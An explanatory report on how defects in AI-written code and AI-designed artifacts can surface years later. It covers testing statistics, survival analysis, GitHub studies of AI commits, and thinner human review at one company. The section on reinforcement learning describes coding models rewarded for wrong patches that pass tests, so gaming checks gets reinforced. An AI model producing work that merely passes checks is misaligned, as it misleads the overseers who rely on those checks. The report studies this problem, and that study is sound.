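# Overseeing AI-designed code, chips, molecules and engineering designs when defects may take years to appear

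## What a latent defect is, and why late discovery weakens oversight

AI systems now write computer programs and help engineers and chemists design chips, drug molecules and mechanical parts. Somebody has to decide whether each design is good enough to use. Reviewers used to be able to read a design, with enough patience, and follow why it should work, and they could wait for experience to correct their mistakes. AI makes both harder to rely on. Designs may arrive faster than anyone can read them, or in forms that no engineer can interpret. Some flaws will appear only years after delivery, long after developers have replaced the AI system that produced the design.

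The flaws discussed here are honest errors, which the designer did not intend. A designer trying to hide a flaw would be harder to check.

An artifact is the thing delivered, such as a program, a chip layout, a molecule, an engineering design or a new roof. A specification states what the artifact must do, so that someone can check it. The contract for the roof, for example, might require it to keep out rain in a gale. An acceptance check is any test, review, simulation, proof or trial that an artifact must pass before release. To check the roof, the homeowner might spray the tiles with a garden hose for ten minutes. A latent defect is a flaw present at delivery that no check had revealed by then, such as a strip of lead lapped the wrong way under the ridge, where the hose water never reaches. Surfacing time is the time between delivery and when someone notices the defect. If the bedroom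 ceiling stains in the fourth winter, the surfacing time is a little over three years.

An oracle is a source of correct answers against which to compare an artifact's behaviour. Roofs hardly need one, since anybody can recognise a drip, but checking a kitchen scale requires one, such as a brass weight stamped 1 kg. Many artifacts have no oracle available. A program that forecasts river levels thirty years ahead, for example, will not have one until those thirty years have passed.

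The Federal Acquisition Regulation (2024), the rulebook for purchases by US federal agencies, defines a latent defect as one that exists at acceptance but "cannot be discovered by a reasonable inspection". It calls any other defect present at acceptance "patent". The definition used here is wider because it also includes flaws that a careful inspector would have found but a hurried one missed. When AI produces designs faster than people can review them, many latent defects may be flaws of this kind.

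A flaw present from the first day can take years to appear if the inputs that trigger it are rare. Software is the clearest example because it does not wear out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli explained that a program's faults are present throughout its life, and that failures look random only because the inputs that trigger them arrive at random. If each input triggers a failure with probability p, and K inputs arrive per hour, the chance of at least one failure by hour t is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very nearly 1 − e^(−Kpt). The average wait is 1/(Kp) hours.

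A fault that one input in 100 million triggers has about a 1% chance of appearing in an acceptance test of a million random inputs. In service, at 100,000 inputs a day, it would take 1,000 days on average to appear, a little under three years. With a hundred times the traffic, it would take ten days on average. The delay therefore depends on how people use the artifact as well as on the flaw. In physical artifacts, the flaw itself may also need time to cause damage. For example, a badly shaped bracket may carry its load for years before it cracks.

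### Why passing the check is a poor reward

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes how this works for bug-fixing tasks. The model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, but not the tests. The reward is 1 if its patch makes all of certain failing tests pass without breaking the tests that passed before, and 0 otherwise.

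That number is the same for a correct patch and for a wrong one that the tests fail to catch. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls a wrong patch with reward 1 a false positive. According to the paper, false positives inflate the reward during training and reinforce the incorrect behaviour. The model doesn't have to try to cheat to produce them, since gaps in the tests are enough.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 drafts from a model include 600 sound designs, 300 with flaws the check detects and 100 with flaws it misses. Training the model to pass the check eliminates the 300 designs with detectable flaws. If the other two kinds stay in the same six-to-one ratio, the trained model produces about 857 sound designs and 143 with undetected flaws per 1,000 drafts. The model has improved, and its pass rate has risen from 70% to 100%, but the number of designs with flaws the check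 cannot detect has also risen, from 100 to 143, and these are now the only flawed designs it produces.

The proportion may not stay at six to one. A model that learns to avoid the visible mistakes may pick up general skill that also removes some of the invisible ones. But designs that are only good enough to pass the tests may be easier to find than sound ones, in which case the proportion gets worse. The reward is the same in either case, so a developer who watches only the pass rate can't tell which is happening.

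Even without training, a check removes the defects it can detect and leaves the rest. Beizer (1990), in *Software Testing Techniques*, named this the pesticide paradox and wrote that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" on which the method has no effect. With reinforcement learning, the designer also acquires habits that produce the defects the check misses.

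*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 2.3% of the rewarded attempts it sampled from Open-SWE-Traces, an NVIDIA data set, were wrong fixes. Such counts tend to be underestimates, because an auditor can count only the flaws that some stronger check exposes. For example, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* counts a passing patch as a false positive only if two language models judge it wrong and a script then demonstrates the fault. The script must give the same output on the original code and the reference fix, but a different output on the patch. This rule misses a patch that repairs half the problem and breaks nothing else.

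Human reviewers produced a much larger figure. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The AI patches had all passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. According to the news site The Decoder, the maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches and would have rejected about half. This figure doesn't measure latent defects, because maintainers also reject code that works but is clumsy or doesn't fit the project. It is also limited to AI systems from mid-2024 to late 2025. But it shows that competent reviewers may object to much of the work that passes automated tests.

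### Evidence about the designer arrives late

If flaws take three years to surface and developers replace their models every six months, a model's sixth successor is going into service when the first flaws in its designs come to light. Retraining or withdrawing the model responsible would do little good, because nobody is using it any more. By then, five later models have also delivered work, and the people who chose them had little more than acceptance checks to go by.

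In practice, flaws take varying amounts of time to surface, so some evidence comes sooner. If these times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of three years, about 15% of the flaws in a given design will surface within six months. But when flaws differ in kind, those that surface early are a poor sample of the rest. Most are triggered by common inputs, and few require a leap year or a rare combination of drugs. A model can therefore build up a good record on flaws that surface quickly before there is any evidence of how it does on slower ones.

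Late evidence is still useful. Successive models often share training data and methods, and their designs may pass through the same acceptance check. A flaw found in the oldest model's work points to a gap in that check, which has probably let through similar flaws from every model since. Engineers can fix the check and re-examine everything already delivered. However, they cannot tell from a three-year-old design how often the newest model makes the same mistake. That rate may have fallen to zero or doubled.

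### Hidden defects accumulate

New defects accumulate while earlier ones remain undiscovered. Little's law, a theorem about queues, gives the average size of the resulting stock as the average inflow multiplied by the average time an item stays. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, illustrate it with a wine rack that holds 160 bottles on average. The owners buy 96 bottles a year, so they can work out, without dating any bottles, that the average one stays for 160/96 years, or about 20 months. The law requires a steady state, but it holds regardless of the order in which items leave or how their waiting times are spread around the average.

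In an invented example, an organisation's designers, human and AI, create 1,000 defects a month. Its acceptance checks catch 90% of them, so 100 a month get through, and these take 36 months on average to surface. The stock of hidden defects at any time is therefore 100 × 36 = 3,600. Then AI doubles the output, and defects double with it to 2,000 a month. The reviewers have twice as much to read, and their catch rate falls to 80%. Now 400 defects a month get through, and the hidden stock eventually settles at 400 × 36 = 14,400, four times its previous level.

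The transition from one level to the other is hard to detect while it is happening. If every defect takes exactly 36 months to surface, then for three years after the change the only defects discovered are those introduced before it, still 100 a month. The stock of undiscovered defects grows by 300 a month during that time, but a manager who counts trouble reports notices nothing. In month 37 the reports jump to 400. If surfacing times varied, the rise would begin earlier and be gradual, but it would still trail the cause by years. If output keeps growing, there is no steady state, and the reports always reflect a smaller operation than the current one.

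By the same arithmetic, restoring the 90% catch rate at the doubled output would halve the stock to 7,200. Alternatively, the organisation could shorten the wait by searching released artifacts for defects before they cause harm. If that cut the average wait to nine months, the stock would return to 3,600 even with 400 defects a month getting through. This assumes that a deliberate search can find the defects, and it is an open question whether checking a design is easier than making one.

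### How much testing can show

More testing before delivery works for ordinary levels of reliability, and statisticians can calculate how well. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the calculation to surgeons who were reporting operations without a single complication. They used a formula from the statistician Hanley called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above about 30, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/n.

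If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after n clean trials. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small. So 300 clean trials support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. A tester needs 300 million clean trials to rule out, at the same confidence, a fault as rare as the one-in-100-million example.

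The bound holds only if the trials are random draws from the conditions the artifact will meet in use. Three thousand clean runs of a payroll program on ordinary salaries give little evidence of how it handles employees who move abroad mid-year. An artifact that stays in service for a decade will meet conditions that nobody could have sampled when it was tested. Each trial also needs a person or system that can tell a right result from a wrong one.

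When failure can kill, the amount of testing required is impractical. Butler and Finelli, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, considered computers that control aircraft and nuclear reactors, for which the customary requirement was a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion over a mission of one to ten hours. At a rate of one failure per billion hours, a tester with one machine would have to run it for about 114,000 years to expect a single failure. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure.

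Their worked example is stricter, allowing a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission, or one failure in ten billion hours. One machine would need more than a million years on average to produce one failure, and ten thousand machines would need 114 years. One failure is also not enough evidence to keep the risk of a wrong verdict to a few per cent. For that, the test must run until the third failure, which would take ten thousand machines 342 years.

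Butler and Finelli then examined ways around the problem. One is to remove bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair failed on fewer than one in a thousand after its sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability. But each bug causes failures less often than the one before, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

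Another option is to test faster than real time. A system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it could be shown to meet the required reliability in about 16 months. A flight computer that receives ten inputs a second gains nothing, because at a tenth of a second per input the test can run no faster than real use. Checking whether each answer is correct often takes longer than producing it, which also slows the test.

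Separate teams can write three versions of a program and let the versions vote, but this redundancy works well only if the versions fail independently. If each fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and coincident failures were far more common than independence would allow. For better programs, testing can't settle whether failures are independent. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours, joint failures are about a thousand times more frequent than independence predicts. Yet a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

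That leaves either relaxing the requirement to a level that tests can demonstrate or no longer trying to establish it by experiment. Butler and Finelli liked neither option. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise judged that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Very reliable software may still exist, but running it cannot show that it is that reliable. A stronger claim has to rest on reasoning about what is inside the artifact, and mathematical proof is the strictest form of such reasoning.

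Most artifacts have easier requirements. If a shop's website is allowed to fail once in a thousand hours, 3,000 hours of realistic traffic without a failure are enough to support the claim that it meets that requirement, and 200 copies running in parallel can complete the test in 15 hours. The difficulty arises with rare failures that have grave results, and with mild failures in artifacts with so many copies running that even a rare fault appears somewhere every day.

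### Censoring

Tests before delivery miss rare defects, so researchers can also follow artifacts after delivery and count the defects that appear. This count is limited by censoring, which means that the study ends before some defects have had time to appear. An artifact with no known defect after 18 months may be sound, or it may have one that will surface in month 30. The researcher knows only that any defect it has takes more than 18 months to surface.

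Because defects can take years to appear, raw defect counts tend to make newer artifacts look better than older ones. Suppose a company compares programs that people wrote five years ago with programs that AI wrote six months ago. It finds fewer known defects per program in the second group, but defects in the older programs have had ten times as long to appear. Survival analysis addresses this by comparing artifacts at the same age and counting each one only for the period in which it was observed. A six-month-old program then contributes to the estimated failure rate for the first six months, but not for later periods.

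Survival analysis corrects the comparison but cannot supply data from after the study period. If no AI-written program in the sample is older than 18 months, there are no data on the third year, and any estimate for that year depends on an assumption about how the survival curve continues. Studies that follow AI-written commits on GitHub after merging have this limit because the code is still new.

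When few artifacts fail, even the part of the curve that researchers observe is uncertain. If the true chance of a defect surfacing during a study is 1% in one group of 100 artifacts and 2% in another, the second group will, by chance, show no more failures than the first in about two studies out of five. AI can produce many more artifacts, which would make the comparison more precise, but a larger sample of young programs doesn't show how often defects surface in later years. Researchers have to wait to learn that, and by then the results apply to models that developers have already retired.

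## AI-written commits on GitHub, followed after merging

Software is easier to follow after delivery than most artifacts because programmers keep its full history. Many open-source projects store their code on the website GitHub in repositories, which hold a project's files and a record of every change to them. Each recorded change, called a commit, has an author, a date and a short message. Developers often submit commits in a pull request, which others can review before someone merges it into the project. Merging counts as delivery here. Years later, anyone can look up which commit added or changed a given line.

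AI coding tools often sign their commits, either by working from their own account or by adding a line to the commit message that names the tool as co-author. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used these signatures to collect about 302,600 AI-written commits from GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. The commits came from 6,299 public repositories, each with at least 100 stars, which are GitHub's version of bookmarks. They analyzed files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript.

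### What a static analyser can see

Static analysers check code for suspect patterns, such as the use of an undefined variable, without running the code. Liu and colleagues ran their analysers on each changed file as it stood just before and just after the commit. They matched the warnings in the two versions, allowing for lines that had moved. They counted a warning against the commit only if it was new and fell on a line that the commit had changed. They then analysed the latest version of each repository and looked for the same warning with the same surrounding code.

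Of the 484,366 issues found, 89.3% were code smells, which make a program harder to understand or change but may never cause a failure. Another 6.0% were correctness issues, which can make the program fail when it runs. More than four-fifths of these were undefined variables or references. The remaining 4.7% were security issues, some of which become dangerous only if other code changes later.

The share of commits that introduced at least one issue ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. The differences may reflect how people use each tool as much as the tools themselves. Commits that introduced any issues introduced an average of 17.5. Only 1,650 commits, about one in 180, introduced a correctness issue. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms.

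AI commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 versus 432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

One of the correctness issues was in firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting data from websites. Devin added a call that passed a variable, "cache", which the function had never defined. Python doesn't check for undefined variables until it runs the line, so the program worked normally until someone used that feature. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days. In librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant but didn't define it. The script failed when it ran, and a maintainer added the definition three weeks later.

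A static analyser could have flagged both mistakes on the day of the commit, but either nobody ran one or nobody acted on the warning. A third mistake, which Devin added to a search tool in December 2024, has a rarer trigger. It is a network request with no time limit, so the program may wait forever if the remote server doesn't respond. The request was still there when Liu and colleagues checked the latest version.

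Overall, 22.7% of the issues they could track were still present. The share varied little with age:

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The oldest group doesn't have the fewest issues left, as it would if projects removed issues at a steady pace. Projects may be clearing most issues within weeks and rarely returning to the rest. The table isn't enough to confirm this, because the age groups contain different projects and different mixes of tools. Some issues also disappeared only because someone deleted or rewrote the file for another reason.

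Survival in this sense is different from surfacing time. Developers may notice an unused variable and still leave it in for a year because it doesn't bother them. The analysers also miss many of the defects that matter most; for example, a payroll program that applies last year's tax rate can pass all their rules.

The follow-up is also short. The search for AI activity covered January 2024 to March 2026, but AI commits became common only in mid-2025. More than half of the tracked issues were under three months old, and fewer than 5% were over nine months old. The search also missed commits without an AI signature.

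Liu and colleagues compared the AI tools with one another but not with human developers. They judged that a reliable human baseline would be hard to build, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace. Their results show that AI tools leave many small problems in real projects, but not whether people would have left fewer.

### Tracing a fix to the commit that caused it

To compare AI with people, researchers need to know whose code a bug fix repaired. The usual method is an algorithm called SZZ, which works backwards from the fix.

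Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but its program charges for delivery on an order of exactly £50. A developer changes "more than 50" to "50 or more" and writes "fix delivery bug" in the commit message. SZZ identifies the commit as a bug fix from words such as "fix" and "bug". It then uses a command called git blame to find the earlier commit that last changed the line the developer replaced, and treats that earlier commit as the suspected cause.

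The method makes mistakes. If someone had re-indented the line in the meantime, SZZ would attribute the bug to them. If the fix only adds a missing check, there is no old line to trace. SZZ may also count a commit that fixes a spelling mistake as a bug fix. Because it starts from fixes, it never finds a bug that nobody has repaired.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compares 2,275 merged AI pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones from popular Python projects. It uses SZZ, an algorithm that traces bug fixes back to the commits that probably introduced the bugs, to count the pull requests in each group that contained at least one such commit.

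Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, used a coarser version on an archive of more than 180 million repositories. For each human bug fix, they found the commit that had last changed the same file, even if it had changed a different line. They compared how often that earlier commit came from an AI tool with the tool's share of all commits in the project. A ratio of 1 means that AI commits came just before human bug fixes as often as their share of commits predicts.

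Other researchers trace each line that a commit or pull request added forwards until a later commit changes or deletes it, then classify that later commit by its message. This method also tracks lines that nobody has changed or deleted, so survival analysis can include them. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests in this way until the end of 2025. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed commits in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026.

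Both forward studies report hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.83 means that, among lines that have survived equally long, developers change AI lines at 83% of the rate for human lines.

| Study | Direction | AI code compared with human code |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Forwards | Changed less often (hazard ratio 0.83); bug fixes are 35.6% of the commits that change it, against 32.5% |
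| Xia and Miller | Forwards | Changed about as often (1.11, not significant); changed by bug fixes more often (1.51) |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Backwards | Precedes human bug fixes less often than its share of commits predicts (ratios of 0.33 to 0.56) |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Backwards | Slightly less likely to contain a bug-causing commit; mostly not significant |

### Why the comparisons disagree

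The forward studies conflict less than they appear to on how often developers change AI code. A few huge pull requests can dominate a count of lines. One pull request supplied 41.6% of all the lines that Devin added in the data of Rahman and colleagues, who therefore gave every pull request the same weight and got the ratio of 0.83. When they weighted every line equally, the ratio was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.20. Xia and Miller's ratio of 1.11 has an interval from 0.85 to 1.45. The two intervals overlap widely, and both include 1, the ratio that would mean no difference.

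The lower rate of change was clear for code from Copilot and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but Devin's code changed about as often as human code. There was no difference in the first two weeks after merging, and most of the gap appeared after 90 days.

The studies disagree more about bug fixes. Rahman and colleagues found that fixes made up a slightly larger share of the commits that changed AI code than of those that changed human code, but the difference could be due to chance. If AI code is also changed about as often as human code, or less often, that would mean it doesn't get many more fixes. Xia and Miller measured the rate directly and found that within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of AI lines and 2.7% of human lines, a difference of 13 lines in every thousand. The hazard ratio was 1.51, with an interval from 1.06 to 2.16, so the true rate for AI lines could be anywhere from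 6% higher than the rate for human lines to more than double it.

Xia and Miller's result is the most direct evidence of the four on defects that have surfaced, because it measures fixes per line and allows for code of different ages. It still depends on how hard people look, since developers will find more bugs in AI code if they distrust it and test it more. Commit messages are also only a rough guide to what a change did, and Rahman and colleagues showed how easily they can mislead. One of their keywords for security work was "auth", short for authentication. When they let keywords match inside longer words, "auth" matched "Co-authored-by", the label with which AI tools sign commits, and the apparent share of testing and security work on AI code rose from 3.9% to 29.7%.

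The studies also cover different AI code. Rahman and colleagues and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus found that AIDev misses 79% of the repositories whose commits show the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Searching commits misses nearly all the repositories that use Codex. A search for commits by Claude Code's own account found 28,154, while a search that also included signatures in commit messages found 850,157.

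AI-written code without any signature is counted as human-written, which makes the two groups more alike and tends to hide any real difference between them, in either direction.

Khosravani and Mockus's low ratios could arise even if AI code and human code were equally good. If a project had 100 commits a year for ten years, and an AI tool wrote half of the last year's commits, the tool wrote 5% of all commits. If one human commit in ten fixes a bug, people made 95 fixes, only five of them in the last year. If AI commits came just before half of those five, they preceded 2.5 of the 95 fixes, or 2.6%. The ratio of 2.6% to 5% is 0.53, which is below 1 even though the AI code in this example is as good as the human code. The ratios are therefore biased downwards unless the count leaves out fixes from before each project adopted AI.

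The count also includes only fixes made by people. In Xia and Miller's data, AI tools made nearly half of the bug fixes to AI code, so the count could miss many repairs.

Khosravani and Mockus tested their file-level shortcut against ordinary line-level tracing on 357 cases. The two methods agreed in 99% of cases on whether the suspect was an AI or a person. But line-level tracing identified an AI in only 1.1% of cases, so a method that always identified a person would have agreed with it almost as often.

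For a more balanced comparison, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided each repository's period of AI use into four equal parts and took the same number of AI and human pull requests from each. The AI group had a lower proportion of bug-causing pull requests in all four parts, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last, and even there it was very small. The proportion for AI also fell between the second and third parts. The researchers suggest that reviewers had become more experienced or the tools had improved. The fall could also be due to censoring, because there was less time to find bugs in later pull requests.

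Together, these studies give no sign that AI code fails at several times the rate of human code in its first months. A moderate excess of bug fixes, of the size Xia and Miller measured, remains quite possible.

The results also varied widely between projects. Xia and Miller calculated a separate hazard ratio for each of 177 projects and compared it with how often the project merged pull requests without review. The rate of changes to AI code, relative to human code, was about 6% higher for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests merged without review. This rate includes all changes, not only bug fixes. The six project characteristics they examined explained only about 6% of the variation between projects. Projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways, so the link doesn't prove that review prevents the extra changes.

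### Sound code and unexamined code

Git records edits but not how often people run or read a line. A correct line that nobody has changed for a year therefore looks the same in the history as one with an undiscovered mistake.

Suppose an AI tool writes a function that exports invoices to an old file format. The function mishandles refunds, but only two customers use the format and neither has ever issued a refund, so the code stays unmodified and improves the tool's record. Developers at the same company rewrite a working login page three times because the logo changes.

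Rahman and colleagues recognised this problem and reasoned that if AI code survived only because its defects surfaced later, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the changes to it. They found no clear increase. But censoring also limits this test, because the test counts only bugs fixed before the end of 2025.

The same study also suggests that how long code survives depends heavily on which file it is in. Rahman and colleagues found that a simple model given only a file's size and recent changes predicted which AI-edited files developers would later modify better than models that used the code itself. Test files held 35.6% of the lines from Copilot, Codex and similar assistants, compared with 24.1% of human lines, and developers tend to leave test files alone for longer. Adjusting for file type and history removed about a quarter of the difference in survival between AI and human code.

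Reverts, which undo a whole commit, have the same weakness as evidence. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. The revert rate stayed flat at a company where AI doubled the output. A revert is the natural response to a change that breaks something straight away. If a fault surfaces two years later, other code will probably depend on the change, so a developer is more likely to patch the fault than to undo the change.

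Researchers could separate sound code from unexamined code by measuring how often each line runs, or by re-auditing old code with better tools than its authors had. Neither is possible from the commit history alone.

### Building on AI-written code

Some flaws appear only when another developer extends the code. Researchers can study these flaws without waiting years by having someone extend the code right away.

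Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared agent-written and human-written code in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, using a method called CodeThread. They started from existing benchmark problems, each with a human-written program, a change to make and tests for the result. They removed the bodies of certain functions and asked an AI agent to write new ones, which gave them a fully human-written version of the program and a version with the agent's functions. The agent's version had to pass the tests that the original passed. An AI agent then attempted the benchmark's change on each version.

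The researchers tested four models from 2025 and early 2026 on four benchmarks, for a total of 16 comparisons. In 12 of them, the agent's completion rate on follow-on tasks was 1.0 to 13.1 percentage points lower when it built on agent-written code. The rate was higher in three and the same in one.

The largest drop, for the Chinese model GLM 4.7, came from a benchmark of long changes to professional software. Some of the other figures rest on very little data. One benchmark had only 16 tasks that could be compared across all four models, so GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on it amounts to two tasks. Each agent also attempted each task only once on each version of the code, so luck may have affected the results. Clearer evidence comes from the 454 cases, across all models and benchmarks, where only one of the two attempts succeeded. In 64.3% of them, it was the attempt on human code.

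Standard measures of code length and complexity mostly did not predict these failures, but small differences in behaviour were better predictors. For example, a human-written function might stop with an error when a setting is missing, while the agent's version continues with an empty value. Both versions pass the existing tests, but code written later that relies on the error could fail with the agent's version. When the agent's version differed in how it checked inputs or handled errors, the odds that the failure would fall on the agent-built side were 1.83 times as high. An AI judge traced about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a difference, and most of the gap remains unexplained.

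A trial with human developers, reported in *Echoes of AI* (Borg et al., 2025), gave a more reassuring result. Nearly all of its 151 participants were professional programmers. Participants first added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. Other participants then extended the resulting programs without AI. Those extending AI-assisted code did not differ significantly from the rest in how long they took or in the quality of what they produced.

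Differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. In Borg and colleagues' trial, a developer worked with the assistant and could correct its code before anyone else saw it, whereas the agent in CodeThread worked alone. The people who extended the code may also have noticed odd behaviour that an agent would have missed. Neither experiment included agent-written code that people later extended, and Patel and colleagues left this case out because it would have required recruiting many developers. Both experiments stopped after one follow-on task, while a real project may build on the same function for years.

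### Published vulnerabilities

Security flaws leave a better public record than ordinary bugs. A vulnerability reported in widely used software usually gets an entry in a public database, often with a link to the commit that fixed it. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* uses these records to look for vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced.

Vibe Security Radar works backwards from the fix, as SZZ does. Its software finds the commits that last changed the vulnerable lines and checks them for the signatures of 40 AI tools. A language model then identifies the vulnerability from the fix and assesses whether each commit with an AI signature caused it. This last step removes AI commits that only touched the same file.

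Georgia Tech SSLab counted 78 vulnerabilities from AI-written code for the period from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026. Of these, 43 were of high or critical severity. One was in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts data on small devices. An attacker with physical access to the chip could disturb it at the right moment and recover secret keys. Such a flaw would never show up in normal use or in a test that only checked whether the encryption gave correct results.

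The true number is almost certainly higher. The project scanned 46,831 vulnerability reports, but only 24% came with a fix that it could trace. It cannot detect AI code that carries no signature, or flaws in software whose code is private. It also counts only vulnerabilities that somebody has found, reported and repaired. Some of the 78 may be wrong, since both the tracing and the language model make mistakes, but the count probably misses far more cases than it wrongly includes.

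The 78 reports are less than 1% of the roughly 11,200 with a traceable fix. This doesn't show that AI code is safer than human code, because much of the software probably dates from before AI tools were common. Calculating a meaningful rate would require the number of AI-written and human-written lines of the same age in the same projects, which the tracker doesn't provide.

### Current models

Nearly all this evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced. The available evidence on newer models is about whether their code would be accepted. In October 2026 Cognition, which makes Devin, released FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison.

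Even one of the strongest public models therefore often falls short of what a maintainer would accept. METR's maintainers also rejected about half of the older AI patches they reviewed, but the tasks were different, so the similar figures don't mean models have stopped improving. FrontierCode grades a change on delivery, so it doesn't measure latent defects in changes that pass.

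## Human review at a software company where AI doubled the output

A project's commit history shows what happened to code after it was merged, but it is weaker evidence of how carefully anyone read the code beforehand. Companies' internal records are better evidence of that, but outsiders rarely see them. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied the records of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

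In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. Developers could use the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code without a spending limit, so the gains were probably larger than at a typical company.

### How much of the rise came from AI

The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not explain the whole increase, because the target could have changed how people worked. Comparing AI users with non-users would also mislead, because early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues.

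He and colleagues therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which compared each developer's change in output with the change over the same period among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use AI, a rise of 30%, while these coworkers go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. The estimated effect of AI is 1.30/1.10, or an increase of about 18%.

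By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The estimate assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues, and it leaves out any benefit that reached everyone in the same month. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09, the latter being the full observed increase. In two stricter versions of the calculation, the average effect of adoption was only 14% and 18%, and chance could explain either figure.

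Whatever caused the extra pull requests, someone had to review them. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

### Less human review per pull request

The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI. Their share rose from almost nothing before the target to about 90% in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

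Automated review made up for much of the decline in human review. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviewers left a written comment on about 39% of pull requests before the change and 21% after it. They approved about half without comment in both periods.

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was growing. The table combines the percentages with that growth to give approximate counts, starting from a total of 100 in early 2025.

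| Human review received | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. Reviews with comments grew by two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote about three such reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

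A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to criticise. If AI code needed less criticism, it would draw fewer comments, but AI-labelled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision.

Waiting times also suggest that human review was the bottleneck. Among merged pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge. This threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up by letting more pull requests skip human review, so waiting times across all pull requests fell again in 2026 even though reviewers did not get faster.

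### Reverts and fixes within two weeks

He and colleagues found no sign that thinner review had let many more obvious mistakes through, which should have led developers to undo and repair a larger share of changes. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. At the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer were 1.4 times as high as they would have been without AI, while pull requests were 1.8 times as high.

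They also checked whether the author of each merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. This happened for about 45% of pull requests, and 5.3 percentage points more often for AI-labelled ones. The difference could come from extra defects, but people who use AI heavily also submit more of everything. He and colleagues therefore ran the same test on new features, which defects should not affect, and found that features followed AI-labelled pull requests 4.8 percentage points more often.

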